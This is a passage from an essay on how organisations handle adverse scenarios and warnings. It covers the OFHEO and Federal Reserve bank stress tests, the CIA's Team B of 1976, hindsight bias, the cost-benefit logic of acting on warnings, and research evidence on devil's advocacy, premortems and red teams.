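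A statistical model then predicted how many borrowers would default, based on factors such as the age of each loan, its size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the borrower owed more than the house was worth. OFHEO fitted the model to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it with later data. In data from before 2000, borrowers with loans for more than 90 per cent of the house's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60 per cent. In data from the seven years to the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

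Frame and colleagues ran the original model with the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, to separate the model's faults from the scenario's. It still predicted that only about 0.5 per cent of loans would default within two years, when the actual rate was 2 per cent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 per cent in 2008. They then restored OFHEO's official scenario and compared three versions of the model. The losses below are shares of the outstanding loans, after deducting guarantee-fee income. The legal minimum capital for such guarantees was 0.45 per cent.

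| Version of the model | Ten-year loss predicted in the third quarter of 2008 | When the predicted loss first passed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with more information on borrowers and local conditions | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 |

The original model gave no useful warning before the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008. The model's loss rate of 0.51 per cent, applied to the whole $5.2 trillion, would have meant a loss of about $27 billion. From 2008 to 2010, the companies' guarantees on single-family homes used up $181 billion of capital. The comparison is rough because the model's rate covers one type of mortgage over ten years, but that difference can't explain such a large gap.

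Re-estimating the model required no foresight about the crash, since OFHEO could have used data as it arrived. The house-price scenario is easier to defend. With the actual fall in prices and the best version of the model, the test would have shown a shortage of capital by the third quarter of 2006, but nobody had those prices in 2006. The rating agencies and most investors did not expect the fall either. Frame and colleagues add that a scenario harsh enough to make failure impossible might cost more than it was worth. They do criticise the scenario for having prices rise over the first ten quarters, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, which researchers knew before the crash.

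OFHEO also excluded loans that the companies had yet to make, for documented and sensible reasons. In 2002 Congress's auditors advised against including future business because any forecast would be speculative. Yet more than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Because of this exclusion, even the improved test implied that, two years earlier, the companies could have survived the same crash with no capital at all.

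Frame and colleagues suggest that the law made it difficult to improve OFHEO's stress test, and nothing in this history shows OFHEO hiding a bad result. OFHEO had to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to repeat it, and had to invite public comment on changes. Its acting director told Congress in 1999 that "the model can't be a black box". OFHEO also depended on Congress for its annual budget, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget required the director to be replaced before the agency received the money. The companies had influence over the people who controlled the budget of the agency that wrote their stress scenario.

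### Supervisors write the scenario

In February 2009 the US government announced a test of the country's 19 largest banks. Michael Barr, who was at the Treasury at the time and is now a governor of the Federal Reserve, describes the test in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Supervisors wrote a scenario worse than forecasters expected, including a further severe fall in house prices, and challenged the banks' own loss estimates. In May they published a result for each bank. Ten of the 19 had to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine of those found private money within the six-month deadline.

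Investors had doubted that the test would be tough enough, but bank shares recovered after the results were published. Supervisors could test banks honestly and publish bad results with less risk because the government had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. Before the crisis, the expectation of a rescue had instead discouraged banks from testing themselves.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made annual tests compulsory. The Federal Reserve now writes the scenarios, estimates most of the losses with its own models and publishes results by bank. Since 2020 each bank's result has also set its stress capital buffer, an additional capital requirement based on how far its capital ratio falls in the test plus a year of planned dividends. Barr says large banks have raised their main capital ratio from about 5 per cent to 12 per cent or more since the crisis, and credits stress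 tests with part of the rise. Other capital rules also became stricter, so the rise doesn't show how much the tests contributed.

On paper, the scenarios are much harsher than OFHEO's. In the 2026 version, unemployment reached 10 per cent, house prices fell by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fell by 39 per cent, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Federal Reserve's design rules require unemployment to peak at 10 per cent or more, however low it starts. This counteracts disaster myopia directly, because the minimum doesn't fall after a long calm period.

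Banks can learn to reduce their projected losses in a severe stress test without becoming much safer. In the late 2010s, some began buying "macro hedges", financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. These contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the contracts were short-term, and Barr explains that renewing them would become prohibitively expensive as a real recession developed. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

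*No Stress II*, a sceptical study of the Bank of England's stress tests, warns that they could provide "false comfort" about a highly vulnerable system. It notes that both the 2014 and 2015 tests found British banks strong enough to withstand another severe downturn. A run of good results can't establish that banks are sound, because weak banks might also pass if the tests are easy.

### The fight over disclosure

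American banks had long complained that they couldn't see how the Federal Reserve calculated their losses in its stress tests. Hintze (2026) notes that Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice-chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021, also wanted more disclosure. In December 2024 the Board said it would revise the test, and that month bank trade groups sued, arguing that opaque models made banks' capital requirements volatile. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes Michelle Bowman, the current vice-chair for supervision, who was disappointed that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

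In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its models, its rules for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenario itself. Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reported that the final version, released in February 2026, was substantially similar to the October draft. Banks had therefore seen most of the test more than three months early. The Board also kept existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first.

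On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) voted 6 to 1 to make the broader changes permanent. It will invite comment each year on the scenarios and on significant model changes. From 2028 it will average each bank's last two results, and it expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially altering their overall level. One change could make the test harder. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and that the one causing the bigger loss will count.

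Bowman says the new system keeps the test sensitive to the risks banks take. The trade groups argue that public comment makes the models more accurate and lets banks plan their capital more carefully. Disclosure also now lets independent researchers look for places where the official models are too lenient, which the bankers at Haldane's seminar had no reason to do. Frame and colleagues could reconstruct OFHEO's test only because OFHEO had published it. But they did so years after the crash, and publication had not prompted anyone to fix the model in time.

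Barr cast the only vote against the proposals. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, sets out ten objections, several of which resemble the OFHEO case. He argues that lengthy consultation could stop the models from keeping up with new risks. Banks will object when a model overstates their losses but not when it understates them, so each round of comments could lower the requirements slightly. He also warns that banks may buy more of the same assets at the same time, because the published models project low losses on them, and neglect their own risk management.

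Barr also said that the proposed new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, equivalent to about $115 billion of capital. According to the proposal, changes to a separate revenue model would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the banks' own estimates.

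The large banks' combined capital fell by less in the June 2026 stress test than in any test since the 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* in American Banker (Campbell, 2026). The smaller fall could reflect safer banks, a milder test, or both. Four months earlier, in a dissent on the 2026 scenarios, Barr had objected that the Board was adopting model changes that made the test milder while leaving out others that would have kept it realistic (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026). Running the 2026 balance sheets through the 2025 models would show how much of the improvement came from safer banks and how much from the model changes.

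Barr would rather separate the test from capital requirements and raise those requirements by regulation to make up the difference. The Federal Reserve could then vary its scenarios without first publishing them for comment. Banks would have less reason to tailor their balance sheets to the test, although a poor result would also have fewer automatic consequences. Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, told Banking Dive that this would be poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

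The new system differs importantly from OFHEO's because the Federal Reserve still writes a new scenario every year. The Federal Reserve can also revise its models after consultation, as OFHEO could, but OFHEO never re-estimated its model in six years. If the Federal Reserve's revisions raise projected losses about as often as they lower them, Barr's fear of a steady weakening will look exaggerated.

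## Team B in 1976 and the problem of false alarms

Bankers who ran mild stress tests understated the risks to their banks, but analysts can also overstate a threat. In 1976 the CIA gave a group of outside critics, known as Team B, access to its secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces. Team B concluded that the official estimates had consistently understated the danger, but many of its own forecasts were far too alarming. Its record counts against concluding from Israel's handling of Jericho Wall that organisations should simply listen to dissenters.

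### Who chose the critics

Each year the American intelligence agencies wrote a joint estimate of the Soviet forces that could attack the United States. Their forecasts had been badly wrong, both too high and too low. In December 1957, soon after the launch of Sputnik, they thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. It had four, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history that Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, wrote for the agency. In 1964 they expected 400 to 700 missile launchers by mid-1970, but the Soviet Union built 1,371.

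The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of business executives, retired officers and public figures, believed that the intelligence agencies were still underestimating Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman proposed that outsiders assess the same evidence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. One outside team studied missile accuracy, another studied air defences and a third studied Soviet objectives. The name Team B usually refers to the third team.

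The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led Team B. In *Team B* (1986), he writes that Bush appointed him on the advice of CIA staff. He took two members from a list the agency gave him and proposed nine more, two of whom it turned down. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) adds that the advisory board took an active part in the selection. Pipes denied any collusion and said he had never met a member of the board before he joined. But the board helped to frame the question. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Pipes opened the meeting by handing out a board member's letter that set out the purpose of the exercise.

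The introduction to Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), states that the organisers deliberately picked members with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies held. The team's task was to find out whether anyone could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimate allowed. No team had the task of arguing that those aims were less ambitious. The Senate committee concluded that this choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome.

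The two sides met on 5 November 1976. Team B included retired generals and a former deputy secretary of defence, while some of the CIA's speakers were barely out of graduate school. Pipes recalls that one of them sat speechless with his mouth open after a question from Team B. The Senate committee blamed the agencies for this mismatch, which made the debate a poor test of the evidence.

### Forecasts and outcomes

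Team B accused the official estimators of "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimators supposed that the Soviet Union also wanted its missiles mainly to deter an attack. Team B believed Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that within ten years they might expect to have enough superiority to challenge the West directly, and that a shorter-term threat could peak between 1980 and 1983.

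The table compares some of its forecasts with later evidence that Garthoff collected.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile | Programme would "continue apace" | None deployed |
| SS-20, a medium-range missile | Soviet Union would keep the option of converting it to reach the United States | None converted |
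| Civil defence | On course to keep casualties in a nuclear war "acceptable"; the Soviet goal was under 10 million | At least 15 million immediate deaths even with full shelter and evacuation, by a later CIA estimate |
| Military spending | No sign that the civilian economy would limit strategic forces | Growth of about 2 per cent a year from 1976, with almost none in weapons purchases |

Team B's forecast for the Backfire bomber was more than twice the real number, though satellite photographs did show the factory expanding. Team B made a worse mistake about the bomber's purpose. It listed the evidence that the Backfire was meant for targets in Europe and China: the Soviet Union had few tankers to refuel it, crews rarely practised refuelling, and their training flights were short. It then argued that the Soviet Union could build tankers quickly and might use the bomber against America as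 well. The CIA thought the Backfire was meant for targets near the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union deployed it for that purpose.

Team B's treatment of submarine detection is the hardest part of the report to defend. American missile submarines were safe as long as nobody could find them. Soviet scientists had spent heavily on ways to detect them without listening for sound, but no such system had appeared. Team B found this "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one without the Americans noticing. But if finding a system would have made the threat more probable, not finding one had to make it at least slightly less probable. Team B had a stronger objection to the official estimate, which had treated the chance of Soviet success over ten years as almost zero.

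### Was Team B right about doctrine?

Pipes complained that critics had attacked Team B's motives without asking whether it was right about Soviet intentions. He pointed to Soviet military journals, whose contributors discussed how to win a nuclear war and largely ignored the American doctrine that neither side could survive one. The official estimators had given such writings too little weight. Howard Stoertz, who ran the official estimate in 1976, disputed much of Pipes's account in a letter to the magazine. But he agreed that later estimates were better partly because they paid more attention to Soviet doctrine, and he gave the outside teams some of the credit.

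The doctrine is less certain evidence of what Soviet leaders thought, because officers in any country plan to win the wars they might have to fight. Pipes begins his article with a remark by Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, that anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail in a war deserved impeachment. That remark is poor evidence that the United States meant to start a nuclear war. Garthoff found no sign that Soviet leaders ever believed they could survive and win a nuclear war, though he accepts that intelligence can't fully settle what they believed.

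Mirror-imaging was also a real fault, but correcting it did not always make the threat look bigger. In 1956 the estimators predicted that the Soviet Union would have 350 to 400 tanker aircraft by 1960 or 1961, because American planners in the same position would have wanted them. The Soviets never acquired more than about 70.

The charge of complacency fits the 1960s better than 1976. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B, noted that the agencies had first said the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, and then that it would not greatly exceed that number. By the mid-1970s, however, the agencies were already becoming more worried, and from 1978 to 1985 even their lowest projections of Soviet warheads exceeded the real number. Garthoff doubts that Team B caused much of this. He attributes the agencies' later overestimates of missile accuracy to Soviet tests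 in 1977 and 1978 that went better than expected.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members. He argued that if the aim was to learn why past estimates had been wrong, it made sense to pick people who disagreed with them, just as a similar panel in 1962 should have included sceptics about the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. This is a good reason to appoint such a team, as long as readers treat its report as the case for one side. Leaks made that difficult. On 26 December 1976 the New York Times reported on its front page that a "New CIA Estimate" had found the Soviet Union seeking superiority.

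Official opinion was less settled. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), drafted by an official, weighs whether to discard Team B's report or accept it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". The report still has admirers. National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints extracts and argues that some of the faults Team B identified persist in American assessments.

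### Alarm that suits an organisation

Organisations can welcome an alarming scenario when their budgets depend on it. In June 1961 the US Air Force's intelligence staff predicted that the Soviet Union might have 1,450 intercontinental missiles by mid-1966, a number it did not reach until 1971. The Army's and Navy's estimates were much lower and closer to the truth. The Air Force had more to gain from a large Soviet missile force because it operated most of the weapons that would be used against one. Senator William Proxmire thought Team B's conclusions reflected the armed forces' habit of crying "wolf at budget time". Senator Gary Hart objected that officials used worst-case views of the threat to justify new weapons.

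These interests don't show that anyone distorted the evidence. Pipes rightly replied that a motive can't make a factual claim false. His colleagues may also have believed what they wrote, since they held similar views before they joined.

Reassuring judgments can be as unwelcome as alarming ones. In 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, objected through an aide to a draft intelligence estimate's judgment that the Soviet Union would not find it feasible to build forces able to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The director of central intelligence removed the paragraph containing that judgment, and the State Department's analysts put it back as a dissent. This looks like suppression of a judgment that the enemy was weaker than some officials feared.

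A similar embarrassment arose in 1982, when CIA analysts found that Soviet military spending had grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1976, roughly half the rate they had been reporting. Slower Soviet growth was the adverse scenario for the Reagan administration, which was then campaigning for higher defence spending. Garthoff writes that Weinberger and other spokesmen stopped mentioning the comparison.

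### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter helped prompt the Team B exercise by publishing evidence that the agencies underestimated Soviet forces. His wife, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, had already written the classic account of why warnings are so hard to recognise, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She asked why Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941 came as a surprise when American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. She used "signal" for a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger, and "noise" for the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it.

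In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which parts of Pearl Harbor. After the attack, this looked like a request for a target list. At the time, however, Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and some American officers thought that reporting by area was just a way to shorten messages. Many other signs pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, and Japan did attack there as well.

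Earlier false alarms also made real warnings harder to recognise. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, a destroyer's crew reported firing on a submarine near the harbour entrance. The fleet's commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel, waited for confirmation because he had received false reports of submarines before.

### Hindsight in the laboratory

In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgment. In one experiment, participants read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, followed by four possible endings. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war had ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different ending was true. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given only the facts in the account.

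The group that did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 per cent. The other two endings were stalemates, and people rated each about 15 percentage points more likely when they thought it had occurred. Believing that a particular outcome had occurred also changed which facts in the account participants thought mattered.

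In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the result to answer as if they did not, or to guess how people who did not know it had answered. Their answers still leaned towards the reported outcome. An investigator who promises to ignore the outcome may therefore fail without noticing. With Ruth Beyth, Fischhoff also asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their predictions, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened.

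In the Gurkha experiment, people also found a stalemate more predictable once they believed it had occurred. Similarly, because the Soviet Union collapsed without attacking the West, Team B's false alarm looks more foolish now than it might have in 1976. Team B's error about the number of bombers was forgivable given what it could have known then, but its argument about undetected submarine sensors was faulty whatever happened later.

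### Starting from disasters

People who study ignored warnings usually begin with a disaster and search the files for someone who predicted it. TEPCO's 2008 tsunami estimate, for example, is famous because a tsunami came. Suppose 1,000 organisations each receive an alarming report and shelve it, and disaster follows in ten cases. Investigators who examine only those ten will find an ignored warning every time and may conclude that shelving such reports is reckless, although 99 per cent of the organisations that did so came to no harm.

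Successful precautions also go unnoticed. If a port raises its substation and a flood then does little damage, nobody holds an inquiry. Defenders of Team B could similarly argue that US rearmament prevented the Soviet threat from appearing. That might explain some Soviet decisions in the 1980s, but it can't explain the slowdown in Soviet military spending, which began in 1976.

Adding a false alarm such as Team B to a list of disasters doesn't correct the selection bias, because Team B is also famous for how things turned out. A better method is to collect every forecast of a certain kind before looking at the results. Garthoff cites an internal CIA review that came close to this, covering estimates from 1974 to 1986 of 17 new or modernised Soviet weapons. The agencies had overestimated the initial deployment of ten and underestimated only one, a pattern that nobody could have established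 from a few well-known failures.

### When to act on a warning

A planner who can't tell true warnings from false ones can still decide what to do about them. On expected losses alone, a precaution is worth taking when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss that the precaution would prevent, and C is its cost. L leaves out any damage that would happen anyway.

Suppose the port receives 200 warnings of a dangerous storm surge over ten years, and two of them are true, but it cannot tell which. Closing for a day and moving the ships costs €2 million, and would prevent €30 million of damage if the surge came. Acting on all 200 warnings would therefore cost €400 million and prevent €60 million of damage. The port should ignore the warnings, even though an inquiry after either surge would find that it had ignored a correct one.

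The port should close only if the probability is above C/L, which here is about 1 in 15. A cheap check can help find the warnings above that threshold. If a second forecast confirms nine tenths of true warnings and wrongly confirms a tenth of false ones, it would on average confirm 21.6 of the 200, of which 1.8 would be true, or 1 in 12. Closing only for the confirmed warnings would cost about €43 million and prevent €54 million of damage, so the second forecast is worth buying if it costs less than €54,000 per warning.

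Suppose that a surge would also reach the town, and that a day's notice would prevent €1 billion of losses. Without a second forecast, acting on each warning costs €2 million and saves an expected €10 million. The port should therefore close every time, even though 99 out of 100 closures will be unnecessary. It would spend €400 million to prevent €2 billion of losses. But staff may stop taking the closures seriously after the first fifty, which would reduce the benefit.

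Cold War planners relied on a similar argument. Garthoff writes that estimators leaned towards the worst plausible case because an underestimate could bring defeat, whereas an overestimate would only mean "over insurance". With losses as large as those of a nuclear war, even a tiny probability can justify an expensive precaution. But planners have no record of 200 earlier warnings to estimate that probability from, and the precaution may itself be dangerous. Garthoff objects that estimators rarely considered how Soviet forces might respond to American ones. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert, which peaked in late 1983, for a surprise nuclear attack by NATO. If a new weapon lowers the chance of a deliberate attack by 1 in 1,000 but raises the chance of war by mistake by 2 in 1,000, the size of the potential loss is a reason not to build it.

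An estimate that leans towards the worst case also counts the loss twice. Suppose the port's forecaster, worried about the ships, reports a 1 per cent chance of a surge as 10 per cent. The board multiplies that by the €30 million loss, gets an expected saving of €3 million, and closes the port for every warning, spending €400 million to prevent €60 million of damage. Hart saw value in worst-case analysis but wanted the official estimate to give the director's best judgment of what was likely. The president could then decide how much insurance to buy.

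## Whether red teams, devil's advocates and premortems work

The CIA brought in Team B, and Israeli military intelligence created its Devil's Advocate Unit, to argue against the prevailing estimate. Team B exaggerated the threat, and the Israeli unit's warnings had no visible effect. However, two famous cases aren't enough to judge how appointed critics usually perform. Experiments can test this more systematically by giving many groups the same problem and varying only how members must disagree.

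Red teams, devil's advocates and premortems can produce an adverse scenario that nobody had raised, get it to the person who makes the decision, or change what that person decides. There is reasonable evidence that premortems produce more scenarios and that structured argument improves decisions in a laboratory. There is very little evidence on whether any of these methods helps a scenario reach the decision-maker, because in most of the experiments the people who think of an objection also make the decision. V.'s warning about Hamas, by contrast, had to get past several officers.

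### Assigned dissent

Most experiments on assigned dissent study two procedures. In devil's advocacy, part of a group writes a plan and the rest attack it. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also propose their own plan, based on opposite assumptions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared both with a consensus approach, in which business students discussed a strategic problem until they agreed. In the first two procedures, the planners had to revise their work until the critics could accept it. Both procedures led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily.

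Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, ran a similar comparison with fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. The groups that argued again made better decisions but accepted them less readily, though this time dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy did equally well. With practice, groups made better decisions faster and members reacted more favourably, so some of the discomfort may wear off.

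Arguing may help groups make better use of what their members know. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either conflict procedure made better recommendations than their average member did, whereas consensus groups did not. Even if a port's hydrologist knows that the wall is too low, a board that aims for agreement can make a recommendation no better than its average member's.

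Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an unchallenged expert, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and concluded that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) is an exception among the experiments. Students and experienced managers who used dialectical inquiry in a business game planned better for the long term, and were more satisfied, than those who used either alternative. Fjermestad points out that leaders take part in the case and field studies but not in the experiments. Some of the successes in real companies may therefore be due as much to a leader who wanted debate as to the procedure.

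Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that anyone can assign useful dissent. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth describes two experiments, both published in 2001. In one, four people sitting behind partitions discussed, only by computer, how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. All of them favoured less than $150,000. Each then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but were written in advance by the experimenters. In some groups, one of the three argued for much higher damages, with the same arguments whether the dissent was presented as a sincere opinion or as a devil's advocate role requested by the experimenter.

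Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position.

The other experiment used a management problem and three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the assigned argument, or knew that the advocate believed it. None of these versions significantly changed the number or quality of solutions participants then suggested. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, but this benefit disappeared when someone who believed the argument was asked to play devil's advocate.

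In every version of the second experiment, an accomplice typed the dissenter's messages from a script, so even the apparently sincere dissent was acted. Participants were responding to what they believed about the speaker. This is a problem for any organisation that appoints its critics, as the Israeli army did. But Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, and a group with more ideas doesn't necessarily make a better decision. The results are also compatible with Schweiger's, because a devil's advocate could be better than easy agreement but worse than a sincere opponent. Schweiger's planners also had to satisfy their critics before they could finish, which may matter.

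### What a premortem produces

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in 2007. In his version, team members imagine that the project has failed, and each privately writes down reasons why. The project manager reads out one reason, then the others do the same in turn until they have read out every reason. Klein wanted to make it safe for people with doubts to voice them during planning.

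In Harvard Business Review's *Performing a project premortem*, Klein wrote that looking back from an imagined future "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This overstates the finding it is based on, from experiments by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). According to Collins in *The premortem*, people who imagined that an outcome had definitely happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Nobody assessed the quality of the reasons. If a port's managers would normally think of ten ways for the flood plan to fail, the finding suggests they would think of 13 with a premortem. The extra three might include the loss of the substation, or they might all be variations on bad weather.

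Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured the confidence of 178 university students in a plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Some students did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a general critique or served as a control group. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone. But once the students had suggested solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. Those students may have fixed flaws in the plan, or the exercise may only have reassured them. Nobody carried the plan out, so the experiment can't show which level of confidence was justified.

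Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who considered a university's plan to give them five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence than those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, the researchers found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group, though such a small sample could easily miss one.

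The best evidence that premortems uncover real dangers comes from an experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) put them in teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to assess a plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Half the participants used a premortem and the rest used brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding dangers that planners had missed in the historical case behind the exercise. Unlike the results of the student studies, these could be checked against real events, but the experiment had at most 25 teams.

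Premortems also seem to help professional auditors. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) summarises an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) in which 111 auditors from a large accounting firm looked for possible fraud. They identified more risks, and risks of higher quality, with a premortem than with brainstorming.

A premortem can still lead people to focus on causes of failure they can't control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made participants less confident, especially compared with imagining success. But they also blamed the failure more often on factors such as the weather or bad luck, and they were no more likely to act to improve their results.

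This is a serious drawback for scenarios that make an organisation look bad. The port's managers might imagine a freak storm but never mention the channel they had dredged. But the participants in these studies were explaining their own individual failures. In a team, somebody from another department may be willing to mention the channel.

Records from real projects provide little evidence on whether premortems prevent failures. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by a group of US nuclear contractors, covers 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. They took about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks in all. In the projects that went on to compile a full list of risks, 74 per cent of the entries came from the premortem and the rest from later reviews. The contractors concluded that the technique was far more efficient than others.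 But the premortem came first, which gave it the first chance to identify the obvious risks, and the report doesn't compare the projects' outcomes with those of similar projects that had no premortem.

### From students to a general staff

Fjermestad notes that the groups in experiments on structured conflict consist mostly of students. A student typically spends an hour judging somebody else's plan, whereas a staff officer may have worked on the plan for a year and may need the commander's approval to be promoted. The studies of middle managers and defence engineers show that experienced people benefit too, but they don't recreate the pressure of a real headquarters, because no participant's superior had staked a reputation on the plan. A premortem might achieve less where the boss is committed to the plan, or more where staff have been withholding many concerns.

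Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a pre-mortem*, describe using premortems on American defence strategies. Jim Miller learned the method from Paul Van Riper, the Red commander in Millennium Challenge, while leading an outside red team that reviewed military concepts for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. They write that in about two dozen reviews, the red team and the officials who sponsored the work always learned something new from a premortem.

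They also warn that a premortem can be dangerous to a plan's supporters. Opponents could tell the secretary of defence that reviewers had found a dozen major problems in an hour. Somebody could leak the results to Congress or the press, or use them to weaken the plan. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held their premortems in a trusted group and kept no written record.

That probably encourages candid answers, but it makes it harder for an unwelcome scenario to reach anyone outside the group. It also prevents anyone from checking later what the planners knew. If TEPCO had kept no records of its tsunami meetings, the Japanese courts would have had much less evidence.

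Klein describes a premortem held by a team developing software for planners of air campaigns. A member who had previously said nothing pointed out that the algorithms would run badly on laptops in the field. The developers then disclosed a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and using it contributed to the project's success. However, Klein is the method's leading promoter, and people can admit a software problem much more easily than a mistake in a war plan.

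Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015) sets out six conditions for a useful red team, drawn from interviews with people who had worked on red teams or used them. The boss must support the team. Its members should be detached enough to be objective but know the organisation well, and should be fearless sceptics who can criticise tactfully. They need a variety of methods to avoid becoming predictable. The organisation must be willing to hear bad news and act on it, and should not use red teams so often that they become disruptive or routine.

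Because these conditions are practical lessons from cases, we can't tell how much each one contributes. Two of them, that leaders support criticism and that they act on bad news, also come close to assuming success, because such leaders are already less likely to discount a threat. Leaders who do neither can appoint an excellent red team and ignore it. Zenko's advice may therefore be more useful for deciding whether a red team is worth having than for helping an organisation whose leaders don't want one.

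### Reforms at the Pentagon

American officials have tried to make wargames more useful to decision-makers. In 2015 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, called for more wargaming, and the department created a central repository for results and a fund to pay for new games. But the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that officials still faced barriers to getting information about wargames. It also found that the armed services lacked standard education and qualifications for the people who design and run them, and recommended that they develop some.

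Better training should make games more realistic, and a good repository could keep their results from being lost when staff change jobs. An official planning for war with Iran, for example, could look up what earlier players had concluded about the Strait of Hormuz. But neither reform can make a president's advisers ask for those results or believe them.

The Office of Net Assessment had more direct access to senior leadership because it reported to the secretary of defence. The Pentagon set it up in 1973 to compare the long-term military strengths and weaknesses of the United States and its rivals. In March 2025 Hegseth ordered the office closed and its staff reassigned. The announcement also called for a plan to rebuild it in line with the department's priorities.

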